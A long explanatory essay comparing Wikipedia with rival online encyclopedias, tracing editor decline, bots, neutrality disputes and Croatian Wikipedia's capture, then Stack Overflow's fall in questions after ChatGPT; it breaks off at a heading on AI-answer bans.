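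Even comparing Nupedia with Wikipedia can't isolate the effect of any one change, because Wikipedia dropped the expert requirement, the assignments, the review and the signed articles all at once. The two projects also didn't run independently. Wikipedia drew on Nupedia's mailing list for its first participants, and Nupedia's founders then shifted their attention to Wikipedia. In December 2001 Wales stopped funding the editor-in-chief's salary, and only two articles completed Nupedia's review after that year.

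GNUpedia is an even weaker example of a project that failed to attract writers, since it hardly had time to try. The free-software organisation behind it was just starting the project when Nupedia adopted the GNU Free Documentation License, which lets anyone copy and adapt a text. The organisation then merged GNUpedia into Nupedia, according to the GNU Project's *The Free Encyclopedia Project*.

### Technology, timing and luck

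Fernandez reports Hill's observation that people tend to attribute Wikipedia's success to luck, timing or better technology, without data to support any of these explanations. Better technology doesn't explain the cases well, because the founders of the other encyclopedias considered Wikipedia's software primitive. Simple software may still have suited the job.

Wikipedia also started late. Interpedia began seven years earlier, and Everything2 and h2g2 were established sites by 2001. Starting late may have helped. Interpedia and The Distributed Encyclopedia both ended before Google was founded in 1998, when far fewer people were online. Their failure is weak evidence about what would have worked in 2001, which leaves only five projects from Wikipedia's period to compare it with.

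Copyright may also help explain Wikipedia's success. Everything2 did not ask its writers for a licence, so most of its entries remained the work of one person, whereas Wikipedia's contributors agreed from the start that others could rewrite and republish their text. But Nupedia adopted the same licence in the month Wikipedia opened and still failed, so a free licence was not enough.

Search traffic is harder to dismiss as an explanation for Wikipedia's success. In comments on Skomorokh's *Why Wikipedia survives while others haven't; Wikipedia as an emerging social model*, a 2011 news item about Hill's talk, the programmer Seth Finkelstein argued that Google had in effect given Wikipedia free marketing by ranking it so high. Another reader answered that Wikipedia ranked high because it was already popular.

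The order of events partly supports the second view. *History of Wikipedia*, an old copy of Wikipedia's own article on the subject, reports that Slashdot mentioned Wikipedia briefly twice in March 2001 and linked prominently to a story on the discussion site Kuro5hin in July. By then Wikipedia had well over 1,000 articles. Everything2 also had plenty of visitors from Slashdot, but they did not turn it into an encyclopedia. Google, however, was soon sending Wikipedia hundreds of new visitors a day. Some became editors and wrote pages that could bring in more visitors from Google, so search traffic could have turned a modest lead into an unbeatable one.

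The same feedback makes luck important. In July 2001 Sanger predicted, from a rate of a thousand new articles a month, that Wikipedia would have nearly 100,000 in about seven years. English Wikipedia reached two million in September 2007. When growth compounds like this, a few dozen keen writers who happen to arrive in the first month can make a large difference later. Fernandez objects that luck cannot be measured, so accepting it as the answer means giving up on explaining the outcome. That is a good reason to keep looking for other causes, but it doesn't make luck less likely.

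Hill's propositions concern why people did or didn't contribute, but his evidence about motives comes from interviews with founders. He did not interview the people who looked at Interpedia or h2g2 and left. The founders could also have picked up the standard explanation by the time he spoke to them. Sanger had published his own in 2005, in *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*. It credits a focus on the encyclopedia, openness, ease of editing and unsigned articles, a list close to Hill's. Wales has offered another reason, that he had to let the community take control because he had no money to hire anyone after the dot-com crash. Archives can confirm what the founders did at the time, but they are much less help in explaining why people stayed away.

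### Citizendium and Knol

Later rivals provide a partial test of Hill's propositions, because he did not use them to form those propositions and their founders made different choices from Wikipedia's. Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and later criticised its disrespect for expertise. In 2006 he launched Citizendium, a wiki encyclopedia whose contributors had to use their real names. Experts with verified qualifications guided other contributors and could approve finished articles. Its administrators, called constables, had to be at least 25 years old and hold a bachelor's degree.

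From January 22, 2007, during Citizendium's pilot phase, anyone who registered could edit immediately. Vandals registered too, and on February 16 the project suspended automatic registration. It opened to the public in March with more than 500 edits a day, and that autumn Sanger predicted that its number of active contributors might soon quadruple or even grow tenfold.

Activity on Citizendium peaked in early 2008. By August 2009 it had 11,810 articles, fewer than Wikipedia had at the end of its first year. In September 2015 only seven people had edited it in the previous 30 days. A year later its members voted to replace their charter and council with Wikipedia-style discussion and consensus, but only nine people took part in the vote. The site is still online and had 16,440 articles in September 2025, about 1,500 fewer than two years before.

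Hill's propositions would predict this for a project with a familiar goal and high barriers to entry. Yet Citizendium also had to compete for contributors with Wikipedia, which had never faced such a rival itself. The researcher Mathieu O'Neil wrote in 2010 that people who edit Wikipedia know they will have a large audience and can start at once. In 2007, someone with an evening to spend on the French Revolution could correct a Wikipedia article that thousands of people would read, or apply to write one for Citizendium that hardly anybody would see. So Citizendium might have failed even without entry requirements.

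Google had no trouble finding an audience for Knol, which it opened to the public in July 2008. Reagle quotes a headline that called it a "Wikipedia Killer". Authors signed their articles, decided whether others could edit them, and could take a share of the page's advertising revenue. Two authors who disagreed about insomnia could each publish an article on it and let readers choose. Knol passed 100,000 articles within six months, but Google announced in November 2011 that it would close the site and did so in 2012.

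Knol's design reversed Hill's proposition about ownership. A reader who found a mistake had to persuade the author to correct it or write a competing article, and advertising money rewarded people for drawing readers to their own pages, not for improving someone else's. Articles could therefore pile up without anyone combining what their authors knew. But Knol's closure is weaker evidence against this design than it looks, because volunteers can keep a site like Citizendium going for years with a handful of editors, while a company may shut a much busier one to use its engineers elsewhere. Google closed many other products around that time.

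### Grokipedia

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with 885,279 articles. English Wikipedia took about five years to reach that number. Grokipedia uses AI to write its articles, so it doesn't have to attract volunteer writers, and Hill's propositions can't be used to predict whether it will last. Its owner can keep it running for as long as he is willing to pay for it.

Grokipedia still depends on Wikipedia's volunteers. In *What did Elon change?* (2025), Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Some Grokipedia articles carry a Creative Commons licence, the kind under which Wikipedia lets others reuse its text. On average, these were 90% similar to the corresponding Wikipedia article. If Wikipedia's editors stopped working, this material would go out of date unless Grokipedia's AI could do their work.

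The two encyclopedias also share 57 of their 100 most-cited websites. Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite twice as many sources, but a lower share of those sources are reliable. Triedman and Mantzarlis judged reliability by the ratings of Wikipedia's editors and by a separate set of scores for websites. In Grokipedia they counted 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars, while English Wikipedia has none of either. They acknowledge that these are a trivial fraction of all citations.

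In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta reports Mantzarlis's early finding that about 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, lead to sources that Wikipedia's editors have rated generally unreliable or worse. Among Grokipedia's pages on controversial subjects, 85.3% cite at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% on Wikipedia. Nearly 22% cite a source that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 2%.

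Longer pages inflate these page counts because they have more citations. If 2% of all citations were unreliable, a page with 30 citations would have a 45% chance of containing at least one, and a page with 60 would have a 70% chance. Length doesn't explain the whole gap, because Grokipedia also has a higher share of unreliable citations. Musk's supporters would reject this measure, since they consider Wikipedia's source ratings biased. None of these figures is an error rate, because an article can misreport a good source or accurately quote a bad one.

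Researchers disagree about whether Grokipedia relies on academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it does. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found the opposite in two smaller samples, one of 1,000 heavily revised Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts, the other of 200 pairs on core topics, collected in September 2026. Grokipedia had a lower share of academic sources in 69% of the first set of pairs and 88% of the second. Both results could be right, because Wikipedia's volunteers have put the most work into articles like those in the smaller samples, while Triedman and Mantzarlis's comparison includes hundreds of thousands of obscure pages that few editors have touched. The results could also differ because the studies classified sources separately and partly at different times. If the samples explain the difference, AI adds the most academic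 sources to topics that had few volunteers and loses some on topics that had many.

*Epistemic Substitution* also found fewer citations per thousand words on Grokipedia. Grokipedia could still have twice as many citations in total if its articles are more than twice as long. A reader checking one of its articles then has more text to get through and less sourcing for each claim.

Grokipedia launched without human editors or talk pages, so readers who found an error could only send a suggestion to the chatbot. DiResta, who had worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that her entry falsely said her team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She reported the error, and the chatbot corrected it about two weeks later. False claims about living people have also stayed on Wikipedia for long periods, and a single case cannot show which encyclopedia usually corrects errors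 faster. But on Wikipedia, DiResta could have argued her case in public, and any editor she convinced could have removed the claim within a minute.

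## Wikis over time: growth, closing doors and capture

An editor has to notice a false claim on Wikipedia and care enough to correct it, and English Wikipedia has had fewer regular editors since 2007. It had hundreds of active editors, defined as registered users who made at least five edits in a month, in 2001 and thousands in 2004. The number peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and had fallen to about 31,000 by the summer of 2013.

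### Why newcomers stopped staying

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, traced the fall to newcomers who gave up soon after they started. To check whether this was because newcomers had become worse, the researchers sampled 100 new accounts from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers read their first edits without seeing the dates, and separated those who meant well from vandals and jokers. The well-meaning share fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then held steady from about a year before the number of editors peaked.

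Wikipedia's treatment of newcomers changed more. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of well-meaning newcomers had an edit reverted during their first session. A year later, 18.2% did. Over the same year, the share of well-meaning newcomers still editing at least two months after their first session fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover. The samples are small, with roughly 80 well-meaning newcomers in each half-year, so the number who stayed fell from about 20 to about nine.

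In a statistical model of these first sessions, newcomers who were reverted had about 40% lower odds of staying, and those who had a contribution deleted had about 55% lower odds. The odds were lower still if an editor had used special software to make the revert. The sample contained so few of these cases that the extra reduction could be anything from 3% to 99%, but it was about 50% in a random sample of 100,000 newcomers that included vandals. The model cannot rule out that people whose first edits get reverted were less committed to begin with.

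Reverts in the first session can't account for most of the fall. If no reverted newcomer had ever come back, and everyone else had stayed at the same rate in both years, the increase in reverts would have lowered the share who stayed from 25.6% to about 22%. It actually fell to 11.7%. Deleted articles, warning messages, later reverts and changes outside Wikipedia could explain some of the rest. Even after the model adjusted for reverts and deletions, people who joined in later years were less likely to stay.

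Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules. Halfaker and colleagues found that editors were more likely to undo a change to the rules when a newer editor had made it. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 they were proposing only 16 a year. This decline is not evidence of exclusion by itself, because a mature project needs fewer new rules.

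Hwang and Shaw (2022), in *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, found a similar slowdown in English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. In each language, editors wrote rules rapidly in the early years and later spent more of their time discussing them. On English Wikipedia, editors have made about four times as many edits to the discussion pages for rules as to the rules themselves.

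### Bots and human patrollers

English Wikipedia's editors restricted AI-written text in 2026, but they have let software remove text since 2006. That year an administrator called Tawker wrote a bot to stop a group of vandals who were adding the cartoon character Squidward to articles. The bot looked for simple patterns in the text. Its best-known successor, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning to estimate whether an edit is vandalism. By mid-2012 ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 edits a month, half of them within five seconds.

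A fully automatic bot can safely revert only the most blatant vandalism, so human patrollers handle less obvious cases. Many of them use a program called Huggle, which lines up suspicious edits and lets the patroller approve or reject each one with a click. Another tool, Twinkle, adds buttons to Wikipedia's ordinary pages for tasks such as undoing all of someone's recent changes to an article and sending them a ready-made warning. Wikipedia was combining machine and human checking in this way at a very large scale long before ChatGPT.

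A study in The Signpost (2009), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, found that half of all vandalism on Wikipedia disappeared within four minutes, while some subtle vandalism survived for months or even years. The average repair time is therefore a poor guide to either kind. One would expect this pattern if vandalism is easy to revert but hard to notice.

*When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) examines how much the bot ClueBot NG contributes by comparing periods when it was running with four outages in the first half of 2011, which lasted between several days and several weeks. During the outages, editors took almost twice as long to revert bad edits. They at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made in those periods, but eventually caught up. According to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), the bot had been making most of its reverts within a minute, and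 no other tool took over this very early work.

Human patrollers were therefore able to replace the bot, but bad edits stayed visible to readers for longer. The outages are good evidence about the bot's effect on the speed of reverts because nothing suggests that vandals caused them or timed their edits to match. They are weaker evidence about what would happen without bots permanently, since volunteers who put in extra hours for two weeks may not do so for two years. The study also includes only damage that somebody eventually reverted, so a hoax that both the bot and the patrollers missed would not appear in it.

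The cost of faster checking fell partly on newcomers. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message from an automated or semi-automated tool. By custom, an editor who reverts someone should answer if that person objects on the talk page. Halfaker and colleagues measured how often experienced editors answered newcomers in this situation:

| How the experienced editor reverted the newcomer | Share who answered on the talk page |
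|---|---|
| By hand, in 2005 | 67% |
| By hand, in 2010 | 56% |
| With Twinkle | 53% |
| With Huggle | 7% |

The major bots never answered the 918 newcomers who tried to start a discussion after a bot reverted them. People who used Twinkle answered nearly as often as people who reverted by hand, so using software does not by itself stop patrollers from replying. Huggle is built for judging edits as fast as possible, which leaves little time to reply, and it may also attract patrollers who care more about speed. A project that measured only how quickly its patrollers removed vandalism would have rated Huggle a success.

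Halfaker and colleagues also suspect that these tools discouraged patrollers from repairing flawed contributions. If someone adds a true fact in the wrong place and without a source, an editor reading the article might move the sentence and find a source for it, but a patroller whose tool has only two buttons can only keep it or remove it.

### The same curve on other wikis

If bots and Huggle had caused the decline, wikis without them should have kept their editors. In 2018, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated much of the earlier analysis in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, using wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). Anyone can start a wiki there, and subjects range from crochet to *Star Wars*. The main comparison covers 740 of the largest wikis, though their research group's summary, Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise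 and Decline’* (2018), gives the number as 769.

The average wiki gained active editors for a few years, levelled off and then lost some. Newcomers were less likely to stay on older wikis, and less likely to stay if someone had rejected their first edits. Long-standing editors had more influence over the rules, and the rules became harder to change. This happened even though Wikia's editors hardly ever used software to reject edits. Automated rejection may have made English Wikipedia's losses worse, but this kind of decline can happen without it.

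The Wikia study also weakens the theory that Facebook or some other new site drew people away from Wikipedia in 2007. Wikis that started in different years peaked in different years, so the researchers could separate the effect of a wiki's age from that of the calendar year. Hill and Shaw's *Wikipedia and the End of Open Collaboration?* makes the same point about eight large language editions of Wikipedia. There is also evidence against the related theory that editors left because they had finished the encyclopedia. Spanish Wikipedia peaked with far fewer articles than English Wikipedia, and when Halfaker and colleagues wrote, English Wikipedia's editors had rated fewer than 0.4% of its articles as good.

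More recent research from Hill's team describes the same life cycle for peer production in general. According to the University of Washington (2025), successful projects grow steeply and begin to decline gradually after five to seven years.

Some of this decline may come from how researchers choose their cases. A wiki must have been busy at some point to be in a sample of the largest, and activity tends to fall after an unusually busy period whatever the editors do. Wikis about a television series may also lose editors when the series ends. Neither effect would explain why rejected newcomers were less likely to stay, but that link is a correlation, as it was on Wikipedia. The Wikia study did not distinguish well-meaning newcomers from others, partly because many of the wikis were in languages the researchers could not read.

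### Protection or starvation

Becoming less open to new contributors may have protected Wikipedia's articles, or it may have kept out people who would have improved them. One reason to think it protected them is that damaging edits had become much more common. Hill and Shaw report that these rose from about 5% of all edits in 2001–04 to around 30% in 2007, or 20,000 to 40,000 a day. Wikipedia's success had made it worth attacking. The clothing company The North Face, for example, worked with an advertising firm to replace photographs of famous parks and waterfalls with pictures that showed its products.

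Hill and Shaw conclude that open projects face a trade-off. Openness attracts the contributors who make a project valuable, and once it is valuable, its members have to guard it. So a growing number of Wikipedia editions require an account to edit, as *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) notes.

The starvation reading fits the evidence on newcomers better. All editors eventually stop, so a wiki has to replace them. If 1,000 well-meaning people join each month, 256 stay for at least two months at a survival rate of 25.6%, and 117 do at a rate of 11.7%. The effect on articles would take years to appear and would probably appear first on subjects that few people watch, while popular articles could stay accurate throughout.

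The two readings are compatible if patrollers were right to reject vandalism but should not have treated so many beginners the same way. Most of the well-meaning newcomers whose edits were rejected seem to have misunderstood Wikipedia's customs. But with 20,000 damaging edits a day, experienced editors had little time to explain those customs.

Recent counts of Wikipedia's active editors can't be compared directly with the earlier peak of 56,400. The peak included only people with at least five edits, while Wikipedia's published count includes anyone who has made a single edit in the past 30 days. By that looser measure, English Wikipedia had nearly 140,000 active editors in May 2021 and more than 120,000 a couple of years later. These figures don't establish a recovery from 31,000, because a rise in the looser count could come entirely from people who fix one typo and leave.

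Wikipedia has not collapsed in the nearly 20 years since its editor numbers peaked. Its readership grew as those numbers fell, and its articles on some contested subjects became much more reliable. Losing editors may have helped make those articles more reliable, depending on who left.

### How departures changed the meaning of neutrality

Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, studied how English Wikipedia's treatment of fringe views changed between 2001 and 2020. He selected 63 articles on topics associated with pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, including health, climate, race, religion and politics. For each article, he took a stable version from the end of every year and placed its lead (the introduction) on a five-point scale. The table shows how each kind of lead might treat homeopathy.

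| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Fringe normalisation | Describes homeopathy as a treatment, with no criticism |
| 2. Teach the controversy | Reports that advocates say it works and critics say it does not |
| 3. False balance | Stresses what medical organisations say, but gives advocates room to rebut them |
| 4. Identification of the fringe view | Says that the scientific community rejects it, and still mentions the advocates' case |
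| 5. Proactive fringe-busting | States as a fact that homeopathy is a pseudoscience |

None of the 63 leads moved towards the fringe position, and the overall trend was strongly away from it. Newer articles tended to start at the critical end of the scale. According to Skepchick's *Study*, a blog post about the research, the homeopathy article's lead described homeopathy in 2013 as something the scientific community regarded as a sham. In 2015 editors replaced this with a direct statement that it is a pseudoscience.

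Wikipedia's neutrality rule hardly changed in the meantime. It requires articles to represent significant views from reliable sources fairly and in proportion, but people can disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable. Early editors generally took it to mean that an article should describe a dispute without taking sides. One camp later argued that neutrality required an article to state well-established findings as facts. The other wanted articles to present those findings as the opinions of particular sources and to use a wider range of sources.

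To learn how the first camp prevailed, Steinsson read the debates on the articles' talk pages, wider discussions and disciplinary cases. That camp won some important disputes early. In 2005 and 2006 the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that rules mainly on editors' behaviour, decided long-running conflicts over climate change and pseudoscience. It punished editors from both camps, but mostly from the one friendlier to fringe views. Editors also wrote guidelines on reliable sources (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008), which the first camp could cite in later disputes.

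Each win made the next one easier. Experienced editors know the rules and are more likely to become administrators, so a camp that keeps its members gains power. A larger camp also benefits from the limit on reverts. Five editors can each revert a change once, but a lone opponent must revert five times to restore it and will break the limit. Some members of the losing camp accepted the new reading of the rule, some fought on until administrators banned them, and others gave up and left.

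These departures mattered because Wikipedia's procedures allow a minority to block change. According to Steinsson, a proposal usually needs about two thirds of the votes, backed by arguments that show knowledge of the rules. If 60 editors wanted to ban a source and 40 did not, the proposal would fail. But if one in ten supporters and one in five opponents left each year, support would reach about 65% after two years and 68% after three, when the proposal would pass although nobody had changed their mind.

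Something similar may have happened with the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid. Wikipedia editors had argued about its reliability for years but did not vote to stop using it as a source for statements of fact until 2017. They banned another 38 sources over the next four years. Steinsson attributes the timing to the departure of editors who had blocked such bans.

To test whether the pattern went beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson sampled closely fought votes on how to apply the neutrality rule to fringe topics and looked up what had become of the voters. Those who had taken the side friendlier to fringe views were more likely than their opponents to have left, cut back their editing or been banned. Comparing the two camps is essential because almost all editors leave eventually, so departures from the losing side alone would prove nothing. Steinsson adds that the raw counts understate the shift,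 since many who left the losing side had been prolific, unlike many who left the winning side.

Other explanations fit less well. The articles began to change long before the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, so those events cannot have started the change. New editors with different views are an unlikely cause because newcomers had so little power. Most editors do not appear to have changed their minds either, since many of them voted consistently over the years. Still, the evidence for the mechanism is a detailed history of one site, and Steinsson chose the articles himself, so it is unclear how much of Wikipedia changed in this way.

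### Was this capture?

Larry Sanger, who wrote the neutrality rule, has condemned what it became. He meant articles to include a broad range of perspectives and to report on controversies without settling them. Departing editors from the losing camp made a similar complaint. Some wrote that a cabal ran the site, and one who had made about 65,000 edits blamed administrators for treating people differently because of their politics. On this view, a group of like-minded editors took control of the filter, drove out its opponents and called its own opinions neutral.

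One reply is that the winning camp tied its reading of the rule to published research, which it does not control. If good trials showed that homeopathy cured asthma, Wikipedia would have to report it under the same rule. The disputes also took place in public, before officials the editors had elected. Wales did not regard the original meaning as binding, and said in 2006 that the "community fills it with meaning over time".

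This reply works better for medicine than for politics. An outsider can compare an article on homeopathy with the results of clinical trials, but no trial can establish whether *The New York Times* is more reliable than the *New York Post* on a political scandal. Wikipedia's editors decide that themselves. Once they have rated one paper reliable and the other unreliable, they can state the first paper's description as fact in articles and leave out the second's.

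Steinsson's categories make the political question harder to answer. As The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) points out, he counted liberal views as part of the anti-fringe camp and conservative views as part of the other, with little justification. His published data also omit how he classified individual editors, so other researchers can't check his sorting. The Signpost contrasts his results with those of Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, who found in 2012 that Wikipedia's coverage of US politics had been moving from left to right, mainly because of new articles.

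The mechanism of early wins, departures and reinterpretation would work just as well for a camp that was wrong, because it doesn't depend on the winners having better evidence. English Wikipedia's articles on pseudoscience improved because the camp that won there preferred scientific sources. Steinsson suggests that the same mechanism may help explain how illiberal governments in the European Union have become more secure as dissatisfied citizens emigrate.

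### Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules as the English edition, but a different camp won there. A small group of administrators controlled the site for about a decade and blocked editors who objected. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustaša, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. Steinsson notes that the site also lent credence to anti-LGBT rhetoric. In 2013, after press reports about the problem, Croatia's education minister advised students not to rely on the site.

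Size probably made the difference between the two editions larger. English Wikipedia has about a thousand administrators, each of whom generally needed the support of some 75% of voters. Between 1,500 and 2,200 people usually vote for its Arbitration Committee. An editor who loses an argument on one page can appeal to hundreds of people who have never edited it. On a small wiki, an editor who appeals a block may be heard by friends of the administrator who issued it. Opponents of the group could also move to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which Croatian speakers can read and write for, and the group faced less opposition each time one did.

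Many wikis have a small group of leaders. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), a study of administrators on 683 of the largest Wikia wikis, argues that peer production is also subject to the "iron law of oligarchy", the old sociological idea that even democratic organisations come under the control of a few leaders as they grow. A small leadership can run a wiki honestly, but if it doesn't, ordinary members have few ways to remove it.

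People could see the distortion by comparing the articles with historians' work or with other language editions on the same events. The edit history alone would not have revealed it, because on both sites it shows one camp winning disputes and the other leaving. Active editors on Croatian Wikipedia could also truthfully say that their consensus supported the articles.

Outside help came slowly because each language edition governs itself. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns Wikipedia's servers, traditionally leaves content decisions to volunteers. In November 2020, volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects banned a leading Croatian administrator from every project. The following year, the foundation published an assessment it had commissioned from an outside expert, which concluded that the group had deliberately distorted articles and abused its powers. By then, eight years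 after the first press reports, the Croatian community had begun to elect new administrators and rewrite the articles.

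## Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

English Wikipedia lost editors but kept its readers, whereas Stack Overflow lost the people who asked questions. Programmers asked 207,204 questions there in March 2014, its busiest month. In September 2026 they asked 969, according to the German site KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

These counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database. The yearly totals below are from the trade news site PPC Land (2026). The last column is from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which summarises the company's annual developer survey.

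| Year | New questions | Surveyed developers using AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 44% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 62% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 79% |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 | |

The number of questions per month fell from 3,314 in December 2025 to 1,442 in July 2026. It then held at around 1,000 a month, with 1,019 in August, 969 in September and 808 in the first 24 days of October.

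### How reliable the counts are

On January 5, 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly volume at "about 300", but no full month has been anywhere near that low. The query behind the chart dates from January 3, so the chart's last point probably covered only the first few days of the month. January ended with 2,910 questions, an average of 94 a day, which comes to 282 in three days.

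Deleted posts also affect the series, because the query counts only questions still on the site. Counts fall faster for recent months than for old ones. The count for July 2026 fell 19%, from 1,442 in early August to 1,175 in late October. The count for March 2014 was about 1% lower in 2026 than the 209,224 given in Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses data up to 2022.

As PPC Land points out, users and moderators have had much longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the real fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the recorded 99.3%. But the correction is small: if a third of the questions from March 2014 had been deleted, the fall to July 2026 would be 99.5%.

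Deletion cannot explain every discrepancy. In October 2026, KIberblick counted 4,166 questions for December 2025, more than the 3,314 PPC Land had counted for the same month in August. Restored posts or a change in the database might be responsible. Such differences matter when comparing consecutive recent months, but they hardly affect comparisons with 2014.

### Closed questions and the decline before 2022

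Many former users blame the site's moderators. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing questions faster and removing more of those they considered low quality. Its author stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, cited by PPC Land, 49% met obstacles such as closure, a lack of response or an unexplained negative score.

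Strict moderation had a purpose, since closing duplicates helps a programmer searching for an error message find one good thread. But a site that refuses duplicates should get fewer new questions as its archive grows, even if everyone is polite. One commenter on Slashdot suggested that people had already asked and answered most of the questions that met the site's standards.

The timing doesn't fit the moderation theory very well. The yearly number of questions stayed above two million until 2017, so the stricter policy of 2014 did not drive people away at once. Between 2016 and 2022 the number fell by about 8% a year. Programmers asked 108,981 questions in 2025. They would have asked more than a million if the decline had continued at that rate, and some 800,000 even at the faster rate of 2020 to 2022, about 15% a year.

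Moderators' treatment of users could explain the difference only if it had become far more off-putting just after November 2022. It could still have made the later fall worse, because users who expect a scolding have more reason to try a chatbot.

### Estimating ChatGPT's effect

Extending an old trend gives only a rough idea of what would have happened without ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used other websites instead. They chose four sites where people also ask technical questions but were less able to replace them with ChatGPT:

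- the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China;
- Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change on Stack Overflow with the change on the other sites. Stack Overflow had about 60,000 posts a week, counting questions and answers, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six months later it had about 40,000. If the other sites had lost 11% over the same period, a similar loss would have left Stack Overflow with 53,400 posts, and its actual 40,000 would be 25% below that. The method would attribute only this 25% shortfall to ChatGPT.

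The researchers fitted the comparison to weekly data from January 2022 to May 2023:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the release, otherwise 0)

The site effect accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect accounts for events that affect all sites, such as holidays. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts than if it had followed the other sites (e^(−0.163) ≈ 0.85). The standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24% for this drop. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average drop was 10%, with weaker statistical support.

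The comparison isolates ChatGPT's effect only if activity on Stack Overflow would have changed in parallel with activity on the other sites without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked that the sites had followed similar trends before the release, and their result held when they allowed each site its own trend. A separate shock to Stack Overflow in the same weeks would still bias their estimate. For example, layoffs at American software companies could reduce questions in English without affecting those in Chinese.

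The researchers treat 25% as a lower bound because ChatGPT may also have drawn people away from the comparison sites. Programmers in Russia and China could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The result also held without the Russian and Chinese sites.

This leakage makes it impossible to extend the analysis past mid-2023. AI models soon became available in Russia and China and got much better at mathematics, so the comparison sites could no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without AI. The best causal estimate therefore covers only a fall of a third, and most of the collapse came later.

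Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different method and found a fall of about 20% on Stack Overflow within 15 weeks, but no similar fall in Reddit's developer communities. Perhaps people also go to Reddit for opinions and company, which a chatbot replaces less easily.

### Which posts disappeared

Posts fell most for the programming languages on which ChatGPT had the most training data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the change for 69 programming languages and related technologies, and found especially sharp falls for Python and JavaScript. In general, the more public code in a language there was on GitHub, where programmers share their projects, the more its posts fell, with a correlation of −0.45. Hostile moderation does not easily explain this pattern, because moderators had no obvious reason to become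 more hostile to Python users in particular that winter.

Losing only bad questions might have helped the site. To test whether this had happened, the researchers measured each post's upvotes minus downvotes five weeks after posting. The share of questions with a negative score did not change. The share with a positive score rose slightly for a while, mostly because the share with a score of zero fell, and the scores of answers did not change. Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, since the people voting may also have changed, but the results don't suggest that only poor posts disappeared.

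Experienced users also cut back. Compared with the other sites, posts fell by just over 20% among people who had posted 1 to 100 times before, and by 15% among those who had posted more than 100 times. Posts by first-time users fell by only 8%. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp fall among new users, and it is unclear from the two studies which finding is right.

### Did people keep the unsolved problems?

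A more hopeful possibility is that AI answers the routine questions and leaves the new ones to people. Knowledge at Wharton reports on a working paper by Simin Li of Tulane University and Neha Sharma of Wharton that supports this for 2023. Li and Sharma analysed about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if the subject tags its asker chose had never appeared together before.

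After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, the highest share since at least 2020.

The share of novel questions was higher mostly because programmers asked fewer familiar ones. The figures imply that without ChatGPT they would have asked roughly 80,000 familiar and 43,000 novel questions a month. The fall in familiar questions alone would raise the novel share from 35% to 38%, and the extra novel questions would add only about one more percentage point. A question with a new combination of tags may also be easy, such as a simple question about two tools that nobody had mentioned together before.

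The collapse since then doesn't fit the hopeful view, at least as a forecast for the site. Programmers asked about 66,000 questions in an average month of 2023, and at a share of 40.9%, about 27,000 of those were novel. In September 2026 they asked 969 questions in total. Even if every one was novel, the monthly number of novel questions had fallen by at least 96%.

People may still be solving new problems, but they no longer bring them to Stack Overflow. The company says the questions users ask there are now more advanced. That could be true of the few users who remain, but the site would still get far fewer advanced questions than before.

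### The ban on AI answers and the moderators' strike

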